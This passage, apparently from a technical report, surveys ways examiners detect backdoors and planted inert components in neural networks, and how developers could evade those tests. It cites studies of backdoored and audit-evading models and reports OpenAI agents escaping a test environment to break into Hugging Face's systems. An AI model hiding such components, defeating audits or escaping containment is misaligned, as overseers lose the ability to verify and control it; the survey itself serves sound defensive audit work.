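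They also prove that the problem goes beyond current visualisation methods. Someone who knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations still cannot predict its activation on other inputs, unless they already know a great deal about the function it computes. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and combining them with real images that activate the unit, although others have shown that a developer can also manipulate which real images are chosen.

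### Similarity scores that change without the function

Examiners may also compare a suspect model with a reference model by measuring how similar their activations are. A common score is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if either model's activations rotate, shift or grow by a common factor, but it counts every unit whether or not the output depends on it.

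Suppose a network has one real unit, whose activations on four inputs are 2, 2, 0 and 0. A second network has the same unit and two more whose effects on the output cancel, each with activations of 6, 0, 6 and 0. The two networks give the same outputs, but the CKA between them is 1/√325, or about 0.06. Rescaling every unit to the same variance, the remedy for rogue dimensions, raises the CKA only to 0.45.

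Inert units can also make different networks look alike. A third network, whose real unit has activations of 2, 0, 0 and 2, computes a different function. The CKA between this unit and the first network's is 0. If the third network also contains the inert pair with activations of 6, 0, 6 and 0, its CKA with the second network is 324/325, or about 0.997.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 ordinary vision models and found that CKA was among the best scores at separating models with different designs or training methods. But models with different designs can compute nearly the same function, so this result does not show that CKA tests function. The paper also notes that CKA is equivalent to a suitably centred form of representational similarity analysis, which compares models through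 their similarity matrices. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably as networks moved through the unconstrained solutions, even when the function stayed the same, but remained constant for the two types of solution whose similarity matrix is fixed.

Stitching is a more direct test of whether two layers support the same outputs. The examiner trains a simple map from a layer of one model to a layer of the other, then runs the rest of the second model on the result. Almudévar and Ortega divide the combined model's accuracy by the second model's normal accuracy. They show that the test has to work in both directions, since success in one direction shows only that the first layer contains enough information for the rest of the second model. For example, a layer's input can always be stitched to its output, because the layer itself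 can serve as the map, but the reverse may fail if the layer discards information.

For the two networks with a CKA of 0.06, stitching succeeds in both directions. A map into the smaller network can drop the pair, and a map into the larger one can set the pair to zero. The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself, just as a powerful probe can. A low CKA with good stitching in both directions suggests that the models differ mainly in activations that their outputs don't need. The examiner can then leave suspected units out of the CKA calculation one group at a time to see which group's removal raises the CKA.

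## Looking for anomalies in the weights

Gradients and activations exist only for the inputs that the examiner runs, so they can miss a component that responds only to a rare trigger. The component's weights are in the model file regardless of the input, so an examiner can search them without running the model, starting with quick checks of the design and then comparing the weights against a reference model. These checks only produce candidates, which the examiner still has to test by ablation.

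### The design and the parameter count

A model's code determines how its weights are used, so the examiner can list every operation between input and output and compare the list with the published design. An extra layer or side branch needs an explanation. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered the design of image classifiers to make an attribution method misleading. They admit that anyone who inspects the architecture or code may easily notice the change. They also expect that similar tampering could fit inside an unchanged design, because trained networks contain many redundant weights.

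Counting parameters takes a few minutes. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward block. A model with 24 layers of width 1,024 should therefore have about 302 million weights in its layers. If the layers in the file hold 340 million, the extra 38 million need an explanation.

A count is harder to judge against what the task needs. The examiner can train smaller models on the same task to find the smallest one that is as accurate, but a large surplus is normal. Viering and colleagues cite earlier work that removed 35% of a digit classifier's weights without significantly changing its accuracy.

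### Unusual units

The next check is for units with unusually large weights. For a ReLU unit, a useful measure is the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. This is 2 for the toy network's real unit and 300 for each extra unit. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to the last layer of classifiers to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a secret trigger in the input. One of its warning signs is a class with disproportionately large weights.

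Near-duplicate units are also worth listing, although only exact duplicates and other reducible units are provably unnecessary. A layer with 11,000 hidden units has about 60 million pairs, and one matrix multiplication gives the cosine similarity of every pair's incoming weights. If each unit had 4,096 random weights, these cosines would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of the 60 million would be about 0.09. Random weights would therefore not produce a cosine of 0.9, but training might, so the examiner has to check how often such high values occur in reference models.

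A unit can also write its output in a direction that later layers barely read. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, call the matrices that add to the residual stream "writers" and those that take it as input "readers". The examiner scales a unit's outgoing weights to length 1, multiplies them by each later reader and measures the length of the result. If a reader scales one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, a unit that writes along the second affects that reader a thousandth as much as it would along the first.

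A low figure from the weights is only a hint that a component does nothing for the outputs, since an activation of 1,000 would compensate for small weights. The examiner also has to include the readout and every later component that reads from this one.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the opposite pattern, early weights that align strongly with the readout direction of one class, which could be a shortcut created by a backdoor. This check gave no clear sign of a backdoor for one type of attack.

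### Separable sub-networks

A planted component may be a whole network that runs beside the real one, like the side network that Wang and colleagues merged into a text classifier. Each of its units can look ordinary even though the group has few or weak connections to the rest of the model. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, developed a way to measure this kind of separation, though they did so to make networks easier to understand rather than to detect tampering.

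1. Treat the network as a graph. Each unit is a point, and the line between two units in neighbouring layers has a weight equal to the size of the connection, ignoring its sign.
2. Divide the units into groups. For each group, add up the weight of the lines that leave it, and divide by the group's volume, which is the total line weight at all of its units. Lines inside the group count twice in the volume because they have both ends there.
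3. Add up these ratios. The sum is the normalised cut, or n-cut, and a low value means that the groups are well separated.
4. Look for the division with the lowest n-cut.
5. Shuffle the weights within each layer at random, repeat the search, and compare the results.

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the chance that a connection leaves its group, if we pick a group at random and then pick one of its connections with probability proportional to its weight.

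Finding the best division in step 4 is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. Let A be the table of line weights and D the diagonal matrix of each unit's total line weight. The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues and groups units that have similar entries in those eigenvectors. For example, if four units in a row are joined by lines of weight 1, 0.01 and 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for all four units. The next eigenvalue is about 0.01, and the signs of its eigenvector, (1, 0.99, −0.99, −1), separate the first two units from the last two.

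For a larger example, suppose a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix connects two layers, each split into a part with 768 units and a part with 256. Connections between different parts account for 2·768·256 = 393,216 entries, or 37.5% of the matrix. If these entries are about 0.001 in size and the rest are about 0.04, the squares of the smaller entries add up to about 0.39, compared with about 1,049 for the rest.

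| Measure | Separable matrix | Matrix with 0.04 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries that cross between the parts | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Share of squared weight that crosses | 0.04% | 37.5% |
| n-cut | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Chance that a connection leaves its group | 4% | 50% |

In a picture of this matrix, the two parts would appear as blocks only if the units were listed part by part. Reordering the units breaks up the blocks but doesn't change any figure in the table, because each figure is a sum over connections. The clustering algorithm doesn't use the order either.

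### How separable ordinary networks are

Filan and colleagues applied the method to well-known image classifiers, dividing each into 12 groups and comparing it with 100 shuffled versions of itself.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | −5% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | −7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | −1% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | −1% |

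Each network was more separable than at least 99 of its shuffled versions, but only by a few percent. In the worked example, the n-cut is more than 90% below that of a uniform matrix, so a planted part with such weak connections would stand out against these networks.

Smaller networks varied more. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each pruned network with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more separable than all of its shuffled versions. Only one in ten of the networks trained on CIFAR10 was, and half were less separable than all of their shuffled versions. The paper describes even the separable networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

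Ordinary training can also disconnect units. When Filan and colleagues trained small networks with a penalty on squared weights, the n-cut occasionally fell almost to zero, apparently because a few units had lost nearly all connection to the rest. They discarded these networks and trained new ones, so their averages exclude the cases that most resemble a planted component.

A separable part may also be useful. Filan and colleagues trained five networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side in an image. All five were more separable than every shuffled version, presumably because different units can process the two digits before the network combines the results. Removing either group of units would ruin the answer. Developers may even want separable parts. The researchers made pruned digit classifiers more separable by starting training from weights already divided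 into groups. This lowered the n-cut to 5.75, compared with 9.20 after shuffling, with no loss of test accuracy.

The number of groups matters too. With two groups, the natural choice for an examiner looking for one planted sub-network, the pruned networks scored about 0.3 both before and after shuffling, possibly because a layered network can always be cut between two layers. The examiner should therefore check that each group has units in every layer where the suspected sub-network would run. All of these results come from small networks and image classifiers, so an examiner of a language model has to build a baseline from reference models.

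### Measures that do not depend on the basis

Whether a pattern is visible in individual weights depends on the basis, which is the set of axes along which the model's activations are recorded. The same function can often be written in many bases, so it helps to use measures that stay the same when the axes rotate.

Singular values are the most common statistic used to look for anomalies in weights. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of terms σ·u·vᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. W maps the input v to the output σu, so the singular value σ is the gain. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) has a single term, with v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. Rotating the inputs or outputs changes v or u but not σ.

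Singular values can reveal a component that is spread too thinly to be visible in individual entries. A 1,024-wide matrix of random entries with a typical size of 0.04 has a largest singular value of about 2·0.04·√1024, or 2.6. Adding an evenly spread term with a gain of 10 changes each entry by only 10/1,024, or about 0.01, a quarter of its typical size, but raises the largest singular value to about 10.

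They are much worse at revealing separation. With random signs, the separable matrix in the earlier example has a largest singular value of about 2.2, close to the 2.6 of a fully connected one. To look for separate parts in a transformer, the examiner can instead build the graph from whole attention heads and blocks. The strength of the link between two components is the size of the product of the earlier component's writer and the later component's reader, divided by the sizes of the two matrices. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change this product. For random matrices and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the link strength would be about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If all the links between two groups of components fall far below that level, the groups hardly communicate through the stream.

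### Subtracting a reference model

Many models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, and subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method for finding new behaviour in this difference:

1. In every layer, subtract the base model's two writers from those of the fine-tuned model.
2. Compute the singular values of each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest ones.
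3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any later input whose activations fall outside the recorded range.

The first two steps use only the weights, but the last two require running the model. With t directions and n ordinary inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, because the newest input is as likely as any other to have the highest or lowest value along each direction and so falls outside the earlier range with probability 2/n. For 40 directions in each of 29 layers and 50,000 inputs, the bound is 4.6%. The measured rates were below 1%.

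Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that normally refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger is present. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of replies to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, perhaps because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the test with rarer trigger words, it flagged 70%. On three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of replies about that topic.

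To find out what a direction does, Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations with the most extreme cosines and had a language model summarise what they shared. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in each of two other models. When the researchers tested the models' behaviour directly, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies to suitable prompts, while the other two used them in 26% and 6%.

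Petrowitsch and colleagues translate each direction into words with a refined version of the J-lens, without using the conversations. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters, including one that makes it bring up whales. In 11 of 12 tests, the method's top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. The method still worked on versions of the model trained to behave like the base model on ordinary text, while comparing output probabilities largely failed on those versions. For the whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word in that comparison fell from first place to 8,582nd.

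They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that switches off refusals, the control's list ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model's did, so that result reflected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. A related search for the trigger ranked it as high in a control as in the backdoored model. An examiner who compares a suspect model only with its base model can't distinguish the effects of a backdoor from those of fine-tuning, so the baseline should include harmless fine-tuned versions.

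Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used such versions from the start. A script summarised the weight difference on one page, listing the words that fine-tuning affected most and how many clean fine-tuned models showed the same effect. A language model then read the page and flagged 40 of 47 small models with a backdoor that redirected web requests, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, the language model flagged none of the 47.

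The method flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model to change it without retraining all its weights. The language model did better when given a page comparing the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. A quick comparison of outputs is therefore worth doing first when the examiner can run the model.

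Other methods are meant to recover more from the weights alone. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) describes a statistic that identifies one of the trigger's tokens without running the model. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight difference in words.

### Classifiers trained on the weights of many models

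An examiner can train a classifier on the weights of many clean and tampered models instead of choosing a statistic by hand. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) did this with features such as the largest singular value and the overall size of the weight change. The classifier made no errors on adapters held out from training in any of three model families.

Such results may not carry over to new kinds of tampering. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tested a hand-made statistic on four kinds of backdoor. Its AUROC was 0.93 on the kind that suited it best and 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on another. They then trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of transformers with only about 2,000 parameters each, such as whether a model had dead units. The transformers used for training had ten kinds of harmless defect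 but no backdoors. The language model's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 on the four kinds of backdoor. In separate tests on the easiest kind, it found 94% of backdoored models but also flagged 20% of clean ones.

The table compares the reported rates. For Zhong and Raghunathan, they refer to replies, and for the others to whole models or adapters.

| Method | Tested on | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
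| Zhong and Raghunathan | LoRA backdoors | 67% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | fully fine-tuned backdoors | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Bulut | fully fine-tuned backdoors | 85% | 2.2% |
| Bulut | LoRA backdoors | 0% | 0% |
| *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* | LoRA backdoors | 100% | 0% |
| Kabra and colleagues | backdoors in tiny transformers | 94% | 20% |

In the earlier example of 1,010 models, 10 of them tampered with, a detector with Kabra and colleagues' rates would flag about 9 tampered models and 200 ordinary ones, so fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct. With Bulut's rates for full fine-tuning, about 28% would be correct.

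Model size is another obstacle. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year backdoor research programme funded by the US intelligence community. Methods that analysed weights were fast and worked best on smaller models for which a reference set was available. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

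### What carries over to inert components

All of these tools were built to find backdoors or behaviour added by fine-tuning, so their detection rates don't apply to inert components. Several of them look for the words that a backdoor promotes when its trigger appears. A component that never changes the output promotes no words, so this search would not find it. The questions that Kabra and colleagues asked about dead units come closest to addressing inert components, but the detection rates they report are for backdoors.

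Subtracting the weights and finding the main directions should still be useful, because a component added after the reference model was made has to appear somewhere in the difference. The examiner can then test each direction:

1. Record the size of the difference in each layer. If it is large everywhere, the model may simply use a different basis, and the individual directions mean little.
2. Undo one direction by subtracting its term σ·u·vᵀ from the suspect model's weights. This returns the model to the reference along that direction only.
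3. Measure the output change and the diagnostic change.
4. Do the same with directions from harmless fine-tuned versions of the same reference model.

In some cases this avoids the problem of removing only half of a cancelling pair. Suppose the toy network's reference model had incoming weights of 1, 0 and 0, and the suspect has 1, 100 and 100. The difference, (0, 100, 100), is a single direction. Undoing it switches off both extra units, so the output stays at 2x while the summed gradient on the output weights at x = 1 falls from 201 to 1. This also works in a wider network if both units have gained the same incoming weights and no other change mixes with theirs.

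A few directions rarely capture the whole difference. In three of Bulut's models, the 16 largest directions accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared change in a typical layer's block of ordinary units. The examiner should therefore also restore whole matrices and layers to their reference values.

Without a reference model, the examiner can look for main directions in the weights themselves. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried this, detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others. A reference model helps only if it is clean, because subtracting its weights also removes any component that both models share.

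## What the tests are worth against a developer who wants to pass them

Most of the detection rates described so far come from models whose developers were not trying to pass the examiner's tests. An evading developer knows those tests and builds the model to pass them, so a clean result can be almost no evidence that the model lacks distorting components. Evasion does little to weaken a finding the examiner has confirmed directly, for instance that deleting two units leaves every output the same but removes 99% of a gradient reading.

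Suppose an examiner puts the chance that a model contains a planted component at 10%, and has a test that flags 90% of tampered models and 5% of ordinary ones. A clean result lowers the chance to 1.2%. If the developer's preparation cuts the detection rate to 20%, a clean result lowers it only to 8.6%. The share of alarms that are correct also falls, from 67% to 31%, because true alarms become rarer while false ones stay as common. The examiner usually doesn't know which detection rate applies.

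*Designing Deceptive Model Organisms that Successfully Evade Auditing* (Duddu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that pruning and weight noise recovered almost none of the abilities that models withheld during testing when the models had been trained to resist those methods. The study didn't cover inert components, so we can't infer from it how often ablation would miss one that distorts a diagnostic. Distortion is easier to test for than a withheld ability in one respect, because something in the model has to cause it and removing every component responsible at once ends it. The examiner still has to find all of those components, which is hard.

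### What each test requires

The table lists the conditions that must hold for each test to work against a developer who wants to pass it. "Full" access means permission to read and alter the weights and activations.

| Test | What to choose secretly or at random | Access to internals | Trusted reference model | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one component at a time | inputs, replacement values | full | needed to judge what is ordinary | essential |
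| Learned masks | inputs, tasks | full | helpful | built in, but expensive |
| Noise on the weights | inputs, noise | full | essential | needed to confirm a pair |
| Comparing outputs on sampled inputs | inputs | enough to delete the component | not needed | needed if the component is a group |
| Proof of equal outputs | nothing | full | not needed | the proof has to cover the whole group |
| Comparing gradients with measured effects | inputs, changes to them | gradients | needed to judge ordinary gaps | not needed |
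| Attribution from outputs alone | inputs | none | needed to judge ordinary disagreement | not needed |
| Control tasks for probes | control labels | activations | not needed | not needed |
| Erasing or swapping a property | inputs | full | helpful | needed if several components carry it |
| Similarity scores and stitching | inputs | activations of both models | essential | needed to find the units responsible |
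| Searching the weights for anomalies | nothing | weights | needed to judge what is ordinary | needed to test candidates |
| Subtracting a reference model | nothing | weights of both models | essential | needed to test directions |

Keeping the test questions secret matters because preparing for a known list takes much less effort than preparing for every possible question. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads and deleted the ads those searches would find.

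They also calculate how few answers a provider has to falsify when it knows the questions. In a fairness audit with 400 queries, half from each of two groups, a provider whose model has a gap between the groups 0.01 above the permitted limit can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the queries, and the provider can't tell which ones, the chance of catching at least one of the two changes is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%.

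Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit queries in a much larger set. The provider has to answer the whole set, and the auditor then collects only the answers to the audit queries through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching database entries without revealing which ones. They prove that the provider then has to falsify substantially more answers to hide the same gap. If the provider had to falsify 5% of the answers instead of 0.5%, checking the same 20 known answers would reveal at least one false answer 64% of the time.

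An examiner with a copy of the weights can get the same secrecy by running the tests alone. The protocol becomes useful when the developer runs the model on the examiner's behalf, but so far it covers only outputs. To extend it to internals, an examiner could request the activations of many components and secretly choose which to use, but would also need to know some of the true activations in advance to catch a false one. Secret choice also fails against preparation that works for every input. For example, two units that cancel each other on every input will pass an output comparison whichever inputs the examiner picks.

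A trusted reference model has to come from a source the evading developer did not control, since two models from the same developer may contain the same component. A detector trained on one kind of tampering could fail on other kinds, as lie detectors for language models have. Goyal and colleagues trained such detectors on one kind of lie, and with the most data and access these reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of that kind. On other kinds of lies the average was 0.67, and more training data often made it worse.

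Proofs of equal outputs are the exception, because they hold even if the developer knows about the test. A developer can't produce a correct proof of a false statement, though they can make a true one hard to prove. A failed attempt to find a proof is therefore inconclusive, and the examiner shouldn't count it as a pass. It may be reasonable to ask the developer for the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

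### The limit set by cryptography

No practical test can detect certain kinds of hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves two limits on detecting backdoors, assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

A developer can backdoor any model so that an examiner who can only query it would find it computationally infeasible to find even one input on which its output differs from the original model's. Comparing outputs on more inputs, or on better-chosen ones, doesn't help. For certain learning methods, even with full access to the weights, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one trained by the same procedure on the same data.

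The second limit is much narrower than the first. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that this limit applies to very specific learning algorithms, not to deep learning in general. The main case is random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through fixed random waves and trains only a simple model on the results. Later work has turned to deliberately obfuscated networks, as the 2024 paper's title indicates. An examiner can refuse to certify an obfuscated model.

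The limit also doesn't protect every inert component that distorts a diagnostic. Gradients and similarity scores can be computed efficiently, so if a planted component made such a reading differ noticeably from those of clean models trained in the same way, the reading would distinguish the two. The theorem rules this out in the cases it covers. This argument doesn't apply to a component that makes a biased model's reading look ordinary, because that reading wouldn't reveal the difference. The theorem is also about telling two models apart, so it doesn't rule out changing a model to disable a hidden component, whether or not anyone has found it.

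*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the full-access result assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. This problem is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported new results on lattice problems, which raised the question of whether such assumptions still hold. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other findings strengthened the theoretical basis for systems that use unstructured lattices, which lack the extra algebraic pattern that makes some systems faster.

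CIRG doesn't discuss continuous learning with errors by name, so it supports the limit only indirectly. Even if the assumption proved weaker than expected, examiners would not necessarily get a usable detector. Anthropic's new quantum attack on structured lattices is faster in theory than earlier attacks as the problem grows in a certain way, but it needs vastly more computation than they do against the current US standards. Examiners would also lose something if these problems turned out to be easy, because the retrieval method that Godinot and colleagues use to hide an auditor's choice relies on a related problem being hard.

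### Fixing the weights before choosing the tests

A developer who can still change the model after learning the tests has a large advantage. A cryptographic commitment removes it. This is a short string computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them, but which the developer can't later match to different weights. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use commitments to stop a bank from swapping models between customers, between a prediction and its explanation, or after an audit. An examiner can use the same idea in four steps:

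1. The developer commits to the weights and to a secret random number.
2. The examiner sends a second random number. The sum of the two determines the test inputs, the components to remove and any random noise. Yadav and colleagues use such a sum to draw the inputs for their explanations, and neither side can steer it alone.
3. The examiner runs the tests on weights that match the commitment.
4. After release, the examiner takes a random sample of answers given to users and checks that the committed weights produce them.

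With this order, the developer may know the choice of tests as soon as the weights are fixed, provided the examiner runs the tests or can verify the results. The fourth step connects the examined model with the deployed one. If 10,000 sampled answers all match, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the share of answers that come from another model. The developer has to record the full input and any random numbers used to pick tokens, and the examiner has to allow for rounding differences between machines.

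When the weights are confidential, a zero-knowledge proof can replace the examiner's copy by letting the developer prove that a computation used the committed weights without revealing them. Yadav and colleagues tested this for LIME on networks with two layers of 16 hidden units. Producing a proof took up to 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. These times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take for a language model, which has billions of weights and needs far more computation for each answer.

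Their implementation uses a type of commitment based on elliptic curves, which now needs some caution. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency wants operators of sensitive systems to replace older cryptography sooner, although officials see no immediate threat. The agency's advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentions recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use. The details are not public, but Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the problem affects anything based on elliptic curves. If someone broke this type of commitment, a developer could claim to have committed to a different model. An examiner who is allowed to keep a copy of the weights can avoid the problem by comparing files.

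### Why a correct explanation can still mislead

A proof that an explanation was computed correctly doesn't show that the explanation identifies what drives the model's output. Suppose the bank in the loan example commits to the altered model and proves that it computed the input gradient from the committed weights. The proof is valid, since the bank neither swapped the model nor miscalculated the gradient. But the distortion is in the committed weights, so the gradient still ranks gender last even though gender has the largest effect on real applicants' scores.

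Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *ExpProof* guarantees that the bank uses one model and runs the agreed explanation method on it, but it can't protect against a model trained to give harmless-looking explanations for biased predictions. To address this, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs of training, which show that the weights came from a stated procedure and data. Such a proof would help only if somebody also checked that the procedure and data were acceptable, because a developer could prove that they had followed a bad procedure.

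The random numbers used in training need the same scrutiny. The full-access limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* holds even if the developer follows a prescribed training procedure on prescribed data and controls only the randomness. A joint draw, like the one in the second step above, would remove that control.

### Training records

A full proof of training isn't practical for large models, but versions saved during training show when a component appeared and whether it grew gradually or arrived in a single step. A sudden appearance is a reason to look at what the developer changed at that point, though ordinary training can also produce abrupt changes. The developer should commit to each version when saving it, since records assembled later could be invented.

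An examiner can also rerun the training from one saved version and check that it leads to the next. Rerunning a small random sample of the intervals between saved versions would probably miss a single intervention. If a developer interfered in one of 1,000 intervals, a random sample of 50 would include it only 5% of the time. It makes sense to also rerun the intervals in which the weights changed unusually fast and those in which the suspect component first appeared. The comparison needs a tolerance, because small rounding differences grow as training continues.

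### Removing idle components before reading the diagnostics

The most direct protection is for the examiner to remove every component shown to be idle and compute the diagnostics on what remains. The examiner doesn't have to decide whether those components arose in training or were planted. In the toy network, removing the cancelling pair leaves only the readings of the unit that affects the output.

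The developer should then deploy the smaller model too. Otherwise the diagnostics apply to a model that nobody uses, and any mistake about which components were idle stays hidden. An honest developer loses little by agreeing to this if the two models' outputs are the same.

Small changes can add up, so the examiner has to check the final model as well as each removal. If each of 50 removals moves the logits by at most 0.01, together they can move each logit by up to 0.5. If one answer's logit rises by that much and another's falls by as much, the ratio between their probabilities changes by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Removing a component could also delete a rarely used but useful skill, as with the attention head that was idle on encyclopedia articles and active on computer code. If a component has been shown to be idle only on a sample of inputs, it is safer to leave it in the deployed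 model and report the diagnostics both with and without it.

This procedure has no effect on a component that does some useful work and also distorts a diagnostic. Removing the component would change the outputs, so the examiner has to keep it and rely on measured effects instead of the distorted diagnostic.

### The access auditors get

Most of these protections require more access than outside auditors usually have. The November 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps with a related task, detecting manipulated answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, each with five inputs and three hidden layers. Given a query and the developer's reported response, a detector had to determine whether the response came from that query or from a different input.

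Access to the model mattered more than data or compute. Given only the final prediction, the detector did no better than guessing (AUROC about 0.50), however much data and compute it had. The table gives the average gain from each further level of access.

| Added access | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.08 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.06 |
| Middle hidden layer | almost none |
| First hidden layer | 0.05 |

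On average, the logit and the last hidden layer each helped more than the early hidden layers, so the averages don't quite support the conclusion by Goyal and colleagues that the early layers helped most. The first hidden layer still added a substantial benefit when the detector had enough data, and they suggest that it carries information about the input that later layers have lost. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier brought little further improvement, and larger detectors rarely helped.

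The study's detectors looked for false answers reported from a genuine model, which is a different task from finding an inert component. A model with a planted inert component genuinely produces all its answers and activations, so even a perfect detector of manipulated answers would flag none of them. The detectors also learned from about 1,050 classifiers with labelled examples of manipulation, which an examiner of a new model doesn't have. The highest level of access in the study was reading activations, while ablation requires permission to change them.

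In practice, outside investigators can get far less access than that. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't have run an ablation test. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

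The law did not require a report of that incident either. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois's law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would introduce federal audit requirements.

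To find an inert component, an auditor would need permission to copy or alter the weights, a reference model that the developer did not control, and enough computing time to remove components in groups. A duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself give the auditor any of these. In a yearly audit, the auditor would also have to state which weights were examined, because a developer may release several new versions before the next audit.
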